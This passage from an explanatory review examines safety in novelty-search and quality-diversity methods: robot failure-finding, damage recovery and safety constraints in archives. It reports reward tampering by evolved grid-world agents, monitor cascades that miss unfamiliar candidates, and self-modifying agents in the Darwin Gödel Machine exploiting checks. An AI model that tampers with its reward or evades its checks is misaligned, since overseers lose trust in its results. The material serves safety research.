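The theorem also assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Given this, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome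 incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it became unable to do itself serious harm.

The proof rests on the agent's inability to rule anything out. Suppose it has tried some dangerous action ten times and gained nothing. There is a computable environment that matches everything so far but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop at ten. The same reasoning applies after the eleventh attempt and every later one. The agent therefore repeats every course of action without limit, for as long as it keeps getting the opportunity. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

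(1 − ε)ⁿ

When ε is 0.01, this is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.7 per cent after 500, and it approaches zero with further attempts. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

Agents of this kind exist, at least in theory. One is Inq, described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more readily it explores. According to Cohen and colleagues, Inq and two similar agents would get themselves destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven Assumption.

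An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never be certain he was not missing something wonderful. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its experience, may also stop exploring when the likely gain no longer outweighs the likely loss.

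Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two possible actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50 per cent belief that this time will never come. Future rewards are discounted by 10 per cent per step. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should explore. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the action will never give a reward rises to about 99 per cent. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop. It accepts a 1 per cent chance of missing twice the reward, which seems reasonable.

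The theorem does not apply directly to novelty search or quality-diversity algorithms. Neither is guaranteed to become optimal in every possible world. Their runs end after a fixed number of trials, and they explore because the program rewards difference, not because some untried action might bring endless reward. Most importantly, a simulator returns the robot to the start after every trial, so a robot that falls down a hole loses only that trial.

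A physical robot has less protection than a simulated one, because resetting its position doesn't repair a broken leg. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a quality-diversity method that learns directly on a real robot and includes a safety constraint for this reason.

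## Using diverse search to find failures

A search that rewards difference can change what people understand. The argument that it rewards poorly understood behaviour does not account for this. If a simulated robot falls in a new way and an engineer studies the recording, that kind of fall is no longer unfamiliar, and nobody got hurt. On this opposing view, the dangerous behaviour is whatever people first see after a robot goes into use, so looking for unfamiliar behaviour beforehand reduces the danger.

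The case for diverse search is most convincing when the goal is to find failures. The candidates are then test situations rather than controllers. Fitness measures how badly the system under test performs, and the descriptor records how it fails or what the situation was like. The finished archive contains severe failures of different kinds.

### Terrains that make a robot fall

In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) tested a simulated two-legged robot in this way. Each candidate was a terrain made of eight bumps or hollows. As the robot crossed it, the program added up five penalties: three for errors in forward speed, sideways speed and turning, one for stumbling, and one for putting its feet down too hard. The descriptor recorded each penalty's share of the total and whether the robot's pelvis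 hit the ground.

Suppose the robot loses 6 points for turning errors on one terrain and 1 point for each of the other four problems, while on another terrain it loses 6 points for stumbling and 1 for each of the others. It loses 10 points on each terrain, but the terrains belong in different cells, so the archive can keep both.

To allow for luck, the program ran each terrain 20 times from slightly different starting positions and calculated

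fitness = [sum of the average penalties] − [sum of their standard deviations] − 2u

Here u is the share of runs in which the pelvis did not hit the ground, except that u is zero if the pelvis never hit the ground in any run. If the robot falls in 1 run out of 20, u is 0.95 and the terrain loses 1.9 points. The formula favours failures that engineers can reproduce, but it also gives a low score to a fall that happens in one crossing out of 20, which would matter a great deal on a real robot.

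After about eight hours, the archive held 930 terrains. On one with a narrow platform, the robot consistently veered to one side. This happened only when the platform was a particular width, so ordinary test courses might never have revealed the problem.

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then trained the controller further on three mixes of terrain. The table gives the percentage of crossings without a fall.

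| Extra training | Hand-built terrains | Hard random terrains | Unused archive terrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built terrains only | 99.7 | 92.8 | 74.3 |
| Half hand-built, half hard random | 98.4 | 98.2 | 87.6 |
| Half hand-built, half archive | 99.9 | 99.0 | 95.7 |

Training on the archive gave the best results in all three tests. Its lead over training on hard random terrains was small except on the archive's own terrains, which may resemble the ones used in training.

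### More faults and more kinds of fault

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of testing three trained controllers. One landed a spacecraft, another steered a two-legged walker over obstacles, and the third drove a taxi around a grid. A fault was a starting situation in which the controller failed, for example by crashing the spacecraft. MAP-Elites gave a situation higher fitness when the controller earned less reward in it. The comparison also included novelty search, random testing and MDPFuzz, an existing tool that favours situations leading to unfamiliar sequences of events. Each method was run ten times per task, with 5,000 trials per run. The table compares the number of faults each method found with the number found by random testing.

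| Method | Walker | Spacecraft | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 30% more | up to 206% more | up to 12% more |
| Novelty search | 56% more | up to 152% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | 17% more | about the same | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on every task. Novelty search did better than MAP-Elites on the walker, but its results varied a lot on the spacecraft, and it did worse than random testing on the taxi.

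Finding more faults did not always mean finding more kinds of fault. MAP-Elites filled 189 per cent more cells with failures than random testing did on the spacecraft, but there was no clear difference on the walker and the taxi. Yet the final states of the spacecraft's failed landings were up to 30 per cent closer together than under random testing. The descriptor recorded the place of first touchdown, and Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places but then crashed into the same edge of the landscape.

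The choice of descriptor affected novelty search much more than MAP-Elites. With four descriptors on the walker, MAP-Elites found between 11.5 and 30 per cent more faults than random testing, while novelty search found anywhere from about 20 per cent fewer to 90 per cent more. All the trials were deterministic, so the experiment could not assess intermittent faults.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses similar searches to look for weaknesses in language models and in programs that play simulated football.

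### A robot arm that stops at the wrong bottle

The clearest example of a search leading to understanding is Fontaine and Nikolaidis's (2020) *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. They studied shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a program guesses which object the person wants and helps move the arm towards it.

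The search varied the positions of two bottles and added five sideways deviations to a simulated person's path. Fitness was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. The two descriptors were the distance between the bottles and the person's total deviation from a straight path. With 10,000 scenarios per run, MAP-Elites filled 63.0 per cent of the cells and random testing filled 48.4 per cent. An optimiser that looked for the single worst case filled 38.9 per cent.

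Random testing rarely produces a person who steers well. Each of the five deviations can be up to 5 centimetres either way, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. If all five are random, the total is below 1 centimetre in only about one scenario in 19,000. A random test of 10,000 scenarios would more likely than not include nobody who steers that well.

Yet MAP-Elites found failures even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly. If one bottle stood behind the other and the person wanted the far one, the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed these scenarios and read the program's code to find out why. The program's cost function dropped when the arm came close to any bottle, so the program overestimated the probability that the person wanted that bottle. The person also pushed the joystick gently when the arm was close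 to the next point on the path, so the program's commands cancelled the push.

Removing the drop in cost made the arm reach the right bottle. A real person could have freed the arm by pushing as hard as possible, but would have had to work against the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced failures from the archive on a real arm and joystick.

This is good evidence for the opposing view, because the researchers found a cause and a remedy as well as a list of failures. They used the archive to see where to look, but had to work out the explanation themselves. The descriptor did not even record whether the bottles were in line. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding a measure of this and searching again, so that people can use each archive to choose a better descriptor for the next.

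### Recovering from damage with stored gaits

A stored collection of varied behaviours can also help with a problem that nobody foresaw. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits. They had built the map with MAP-Elites, using 40 million simulated trials of an undamaged robot over about two weeks.

When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest, with a small bonus for gaits whose speed is uncertain. It measures the result and updates its predictions:

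predicted speed = speed in simulation + correction from the gaits tested so far

The correction is largest for gaits that behave like the tested ones. Suppose a gait with a simulated speed of 0.30 metres per second reaches only 0.05 on the damaged robot. For a similar gait with a simulated speed of 0.28 and a similarity of 0.8, the prediction drops by about 0.20, to 0.08. A very different gait keeps its prediction of 0.27, so the robot tries that one next. The robot stops testing when a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed currently predicted for any gait.

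The table compares the median speed after this process with that of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

After it was damaged, the robot typically needed about 66 seconds and eight trials to find a gait that still worked. When a middle leg was missing, for example, the working gaits included ones that hardly used that leg.

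The experiment is stronger evidence that variety is useful than that it produces understanding, because the robot recovered without anyone diagnosing the damage or knowing why the new gait worked. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) adds that the method depends on a map made in advance for one robot, which may not cover every situation. But Cully and colleagues found that the same approach helped a simulated robot adapt to slopes, even though they had built the map on flat ground.

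### Honest solutions among the cheats

Variety may also offer some protection against reward tampering, in which an agent, instead of doing its task, changes how its reward is calculated or the information used to calculate it. Researchers tested this by evolving agents in two small grid worlds.

In one world, an agent earned points for keeping a diamond in a goal area and lost points for any rocks there, but it could step on special squares that reversed these rules. In the other, the agent had to water tomato plants, but stepping on one square made every plant look watered and so earned the full reward. A hidden score, which the algorithms never used, counted only the reward that an agent earned as intended.

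Selection by reward alone kept no agents with a high hidden score in ten runs in either world. MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition both kept agents that moved the diamond as intended in all ten runs. In the tomato world, where tampering was easier than watering, they kept some agents that watered the plants but did not reliably find the best ones.

These results came from descriptors designed for each task, such as the final positions of the diamond and rocks. With general descriptors based only on an agent's moves, both algorithms still did well in the diamond world but kept no agents with high hidden scores in the tomato world. Under local competition, every agent in that world tampered, because different sequences of moves led to the same square.

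Diversity therefore kept honest agents in the collections but did not identify them. The collections also contained many cheats, often with higher rewards. The researchers could find an honest agent by going down the reward ranking and rejecting cheats, but they used the hidden score to recognise the cheats. Someone without such a check who picked the agent with the highest reward would probably get a cheat.

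### Conditions for learning from an archive

To learn safely from failures, people need somewhere to let the system fail, and what happens there has to resemble the real world. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) recreated four failures on a real arm in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, a follow-up from the same laboratory as the bottle experiment. They did not let volunteers use the system freely, partly because the failures were too rare and partly because unexpected movements might be unsafe. Some of the failures they found during development were faults in the simulation, such as the simulated arm being unable to reach some places that the real arm could. Finding such faults improves the simulator but reveals no weakness in the robot.

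The evaluator also has to detect failures correctly. When a damaged six-legged robot flipped over, its camera-based tracking could report that it had moved several metres forwards. Cully and colleagues corrected this by counting any distance above two metres as zero. Otherwise, the robot might have selected a gait that turned it upside down. An evaluator can also count an impossible task as a weakness. This may have happened in the work of Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues, who could not guarantee that their robot was capable of crossing every terrain.

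A good descriptor lets people separate failures with different causes. In a task where a person and a robot worked on the same set of objects, Bhatt and colleagues recorded the robot's confidence in wrong predictions of the person's next move. This let them identify a slow run in which the robot had predicted correctly. The delay occurred because the arm moved close to its joint limits and had to plan a new route.

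The system used by Bhatt and colleagues does not explain the failures it finds, so somebody has to work out the causes. Watching one crossing of each of the 930 terrains would take about five hours at 20 seconds each, but finding the causes would take much longer.

Even a thorough study of an archive cannot show that a system is safe. Fontaine and Nikolaidis observed that the robot arm worked efficiently when the bottles were far apart and the person steered almost perfectly. Bhatt and colleagues later found failures under these conditions, where MAP-Elites had found none. They searched more efficiently by using a neural network to predict which scenarios were worth simulating.

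Failures outside the map are even harder to rule out. The search for difficult terrains varied the shape of the ground but not its friction or stiffness, so the archive could not show how the robot would walk on ice or soft mud, no matter how many cells the search filled.

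## Building safety into what an archive keeps

The archives in the previous section collected failures on purpose, but in an archive of controllers that a robot will later use, an unsafe entry is a defect. Neither a novelty score nor the MAP-Elites rule excludes unsafe entries unless the experimenter measures safety and decides how the algorithm uses the measurement. Safety can be an axis of the map, a penalty in the fitness, or a condition that every stored solution has to meet.

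### Safety as an axis of the map

Suppose a map of walking gaits has ten bands for speed and ten for how hard the robot's feet hit the ground, and gaits in the top four force bands could break a leg. MAP-Elites treats all 100 cells alike, so it keeps gaits for the 40 dangerous cells as well as the 60 safe ones. Once the map is full, about four in ten of the parents it selects are dangerous gaits, and those gaits count towards coverage.

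Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, built maps of this kind for 18 standard test problems. Each constraint became an axis with five levels, from no violation to a large one. A problem with three upper limits therefore has 125 cells, and only one holds solutions that respect all three. With ten variables per problem, MAP-Elites found a valid solution in all 25 runs on five of the six problems that had only limits. The other 12 problems also required some quantity to take an exact value, and with the basic settings no run found a valid solution on seven of them. A specialised algorithm found valid solutions in every run on all 18 problems.

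Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest that their search may have spent too many trials among invalid solutions. The failures are less worrying for safety than they look, because many safety conditions are limits, such as a maximum force. A designer can also use the maps to see how much performance would improve if a limit were slightly looser. But a user who picked the highest score from a map like this could easily get a solution that breaks a constraint.

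An axis is more useful when something else steers the robot away from the dangerous cells. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, adapted the damage-recovery method of Cully and colleagues to a simulated humanoid that had to crawl with locked joints. The real robot costs about €250,000, so its owners cannot afford many bad trials. The map held about 1,500 ways of crawling and recorded contact forces as one of its axes. To choose the next behaviour to try, the program calculated

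score = expected improvement in speed × probability that the forces stay within the limit

Suppose one behaviour is expected to improve speed by 0.10 metres per second and has a 20 per cent chance of being safe, while another is expected to improve it by 0.04 and has a 90 per cent chance. Multiplying each improvement by the chance of safety gives scores of 0.020 and 0.036, so the robot tries the second behaviour. In 30 trials, the median number of unsafe behaviours was about 29 when the program considered only speed, and more than 22 when it treated low force as a second goal. With this score, the median was below 10 for three kinds of damage and 14 for a fourth.

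Here the dangerous entries help the program estimate where the danger begins, but the score does not rule out any behaviour. If the risky behaviour were predicted to reach 0.30 metres per second, it would score 0.060 and the robot would try it. Each further limit also adds an axis, which makes the search for a good behaviour less efficient, as Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki point out in *SafeAPT* (2022).

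### Safety as a penalty

Suppose instead that fitness is speed on a scale from 0 to 10, and the program subtracts 100 if a gait exceeds the force limit. A dangerous gait with a speed of 5 scores −95. If its cell already holds a safe gait, however slow, the program discards the dangerous one. If the cell is empty, the program stores the dangerous gait, and would do so even with a penalty of 1,000, because an empty cell accepts any score.

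The gait then stays in its cell until a fitter one replaces it, which might be a safe gait or another dangerous one that scores −94. If no safe gait has that descriptor, the cell will still hold a dangerous one when the run ends. In the meantime, the gait is as likely as any other elite to become a parent. It lowers the QD-score by 95, but if an experimenter adds 100 to every fitness value to avoid negative numbers, its fitness becomes 5 and filling the cell raises the QD-score instead.

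The penalty therefore protects only cells that already hold a safe solution, not those the search has just discovered, where the behaviour is newest. Rejecting every solution that scores below zero would fix this, but it would also turn the penalty into a hard constraint.

Researchers still use penalties for this purpose. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) searches for layouts of objects in a robot's workspace and stores them in an archive, a grid of 400 cells. It penalises layouts that break constraints such as the workspace boundary, to discourage them from entering the archive. Unless the program also checks layouts before storing them, the penalty can keep out a layout that breaks a constraint only when a better one competes for the same cell.

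Penalties fit novelty search even less well. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013) points out that it is unclear what the penalty should change. It could lower an invalid solution's own novelty score or alter the distance between a valid solution and an invalid neighbour. If the penalty only lowers the invalid solution's score, a safe gait surrounded by dangerous ones will still get a low novelty score, even if it is the only safe gait of its kind.

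An archive can also let unsafe solutions occupy cells but not reproduce. *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) does this with a version of MAP-Elites that plans a machine's next action by testing small controllers in a learned model of the machine. Each cell keeps the controller with the least predicted time in danger, and reward only breaks ties. Only controllers with no predicted time in danger can be parents, and if there are too few, random new controllers make up the difference.

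One test of the safe version of MAP-Elites used a simulated double pendulum that earned more reward the higher it raised its tip, but was unsafe above a certain height. The pendulum spent 1.1 per cent of the time in the unsafe zone, compared with 25.6 per cent under ordinary MAP-Elites, and its average reward was 1.64 instead of 2.12. On a single pendulum, the safe version reduced unsafe time from 3.01 to 0.63 per cent and earned slightly more reward. A simpler planner that tried random sequences of actions and ranked them by the same safety rule was about as safe on both tasks. The safety therefore came from the rule rather than the diversity, although MAP-Elites did earn more reward than the simpler planner on the double pendulum.

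### Safety as a hard constraint

A hard constraint keeps all unsafe solutions out of the archive if the safety check is accurate. Like any minimal criterion, though, it can also discard stepping stones.

The most detailed measurements of this drawback come from video-game maps. In a longer study, *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius evolved maps for strategy games. A map was playable if open paths connected every player's base to the other bases and to all the resources. Of a million random large maps, only 10 were playable. The study compared plain novelty search and a minimal criterion with two methods that keep unplayable maps in a separate population, where they compete only with each other. Playable offspring of these maps move to the main population. The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, that found any playable large map.

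| Method | Mostly recombination | Mutation only |
|---|---|---|
| Two populations, unplayable maps ranked by how nearly playable they are | 50 | 50 |
| Plain novelty search | 34 | 50 |
| Two populations, both ranked by novelty | 30 | 50 |
| Minimal criterion | 7 | 50 |

The minimal criterion did badly because the first generation contained no playable maps, which left the search random. The most successful method could still guide its search by how far each map was from being playable. On a map with two connected bases and four resources, walling off one resource blocks two of the eight paths between bases and resources, giving a distance of 0.25. Walling off two resources doubles the distance.

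Discarding unplayable maps also reduced variety. On medium-sized maps made mostly by recombination, two playable maps differed on average in 30 per cent of their squares under the minimal criterion, and in 42 and 48 per cent under the two-population methods. With mutation only, the figure was 57 or 58 per cent for all three methods. A hard constraint can therefore remove useful stepping stones, but the effect depends on how the search makes new candidates.

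*Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022) ranks invalid candidates differently, in a search for spaceship designs for the game Space Engineers. Its method scores each invalid candidate by the predicted fitness of its offspring, weighted by the chance that they will be valid. The score estimates how good a stepping stone the candidate is, but only for the next generation.

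A second population keeps invalid solutions out of the finished collection, but the program still has to test them. Testing an unplayable map does no harm. A physical robot, however, could break a leg trying out a promising but unsafe gait, so it needs a check before each trial.

Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, developed such a check for a simulated six-legged robot that had to learn to walk in every direction without leaving a circular area. A gait that is safe in the middle of the area can be unsafe near the edge, so a permanent safety label for each gait would not work. Their program predicts where each candidate gait would take the robot from its current position, rejects the risky ones however novel they are, and tries the most novel of the rest.

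With the safer program, the robot took an average of one step outside the area in 10,000 trials, compared with 908 under an ordinary quality-diversity algorithm and about 1,040 under an earlier method that also used a learned model. The safer program also covered slightly more of the behaviour space than that earlier method. But the only danger was leaving a marked area or, in other tests, hitting obstacles, and the program had the locations of both.

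*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* applies a safety constraint on a real robot. The user defines a set of safe states by hand and writes a cost function that is zero or less only in those states. The program then looks for skills that satisfy the constraint. If the user includes a dangerous state in the set by mistake, the constraint permits it.

### Why checks are weaker on new behaviour

A hand-written check covers the dangers somebody thought of, and a learned check is usually most accurate on cases like those in its training data. A search for novelty moves away from both kinds of case, so it keeps producing ones that the checks handle badly.

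This matters even if new behaviour is no more dangerous than old behaviour. Suppose 10 per cent of candidates are unsafe, whether familiar or new, and the check approves every safe one. It misses 1 per cent of the unsafe familiar candidates and 30 per cent of the unsafe new ones. Of 1,000 familiar candidates, 901 pass and 1 of those is unsafe, or about 0.1 per cent. Of 1,000 new candidates, 930 pass and 30 of those are unsafe, or about 3.2 per cent. The unsafe share is about 29 times as high among the new candidates that pass, so a search that prefers new candidates would store more unsafe ones with the same check.

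Kaushik and colleagues provide the best evidence that checks fail outside the conditions they were made for. They used MAP-Elites in simulation to build archives in which fitness was a safety score, such as the shortest distance between a hockey puck and the edge of a table. To allow for unknown conditions, they tested every solution under a range of settings, such as different levels of friction, and kept its worst score. A robot in the target environment then chose solutions from the archive to reach a particular goal.

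One version trusted the safety scores from the simulator. The full version corrected them after each trial and tried a solution only if

predicted safety − κ × uncertainty ≥ limit

Here κ sets the size of the safety margin. Suppose κ is 2 and the puck has to stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge. A shot with a predicted distance of 20 centimetres and an uncertainty of 6 gives 20 − 2 × 6 = 8, so the robot does not try it. If similar shots go as predicted and the uncertainty falls to 3, the result is 20 − 2 × 3 = 14, and the robot can try it. With κ at 2, the chance of a violation is at most 2.3 per cent if the model's uncertainty estimates are correct.

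The table gives the average number of times the robot broke the safety limit.

| Task | Simulator's scores trusted | Scores corrected, with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated asteroid lander, 20 trials | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Simulated arm avoiding hazards, 20 trials | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Simulated hockey shots, 20 trials | 15.73 | 0.07 |
| Real hockey shots, 15 trials | 4.4 | 0.0 |

The worst-case scores were therefore much less reliable than they appeared, though some of the difference probably comes from the margin rather than the corrections. Every shot also came from the archive and only the surroundings had changed, so the experiment supports the general point about checks but does not measure how well they work on new behaviour. The same is true of the damaged humanoid, which still had many unsafe trials, partly because its map described an undamaged robot.

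A margin based on uncertainty helps because it makes the check stricter where there is less data. Lim and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. In rooms full of obstacles, their program prioritises behaviour for which the predictions agree. In the open area, they also tried prioritising behaviour for which the predictions disagree, because trying it improves the models most. This performed well when the robot also had to head roughly towards the safest part of the area. Merely rejecting behaviour that the models predicted would end outside the area was clearly less safe.

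Disagreement between models can thus serve as both a reward for exploration and a warning of danger. A program can score novelty and safety with separate formulas, but the behaviours that would teach it most are often those whose safety it can predict least well. Disagreement is also an imperfect warning, since models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

None of these studies measured how often a safety check misses unsafe behaviour as that behaviour becomes more novel. A direct test would keep one check fixed, sort unsafe behaviours by their distance from the check's training cases, and count the misses at each distance.

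### Proposals for open-ended systems

Sheth and colleagues argue that a single safety test is not enough for systems that keep producing new things. They propose testing these systems continuously and changing the tests as the systems gain abilities. This would address the problem of approvals that lapse, but it would make progress harder to judge, because a higher score on a new test doesn't necessarily mean the system is safer.

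They also propose several forms of oversight and constraint. In one, monitors that use little compute would screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors or to people. Some such arrangement is necessary because there are so many candidates. FunSearch, a program-search system that preceded AlphaEvolve, took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. If a monitor flagged one candidate in 1,000, people would have 1,000 to review. But the first monitor can also fail on unfamiliar candidates, and no later monitor or person would see the ones it missed.

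A novelty budget would limit how much each new design can differ from earlier ones. If each design may be at most one unit away from an approved design, the system could still be 20 units from where it started after 20 approvals. The budget slows the system down so that reviewers can keep up, but it only helps if they examine each step properly.

Sheth and colleagues do not test any of these proposals. Their suggestion that exploration should stay close to behaviour already known to be safe has the most experimental support. Robot experiments by Kaushik and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues support related methods, but in both, people had defined the danger in advance. Closeness to safe behaviour is much harder to define for a scientific idea or a computer program.

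Models trained on human feedback could take over some of the judgement. Zhang and colleagues suggested such feedback for OMNI but did not test it. Sheth and colleagues warn that models of what people find interesting may not reflect human values. People can also find a dangerous program interesting, so interest is a poor substitute for safety. The closest test is the skill-learning experiment by Hussonnois and colleagues, in which learning from judgements made the agent's skills safer, but a program rather than people supplied those judgements.

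There is even less evidence on agents that rewrite their own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, hiding the checking code from the agents made exploits less frequent but did not prevent them.
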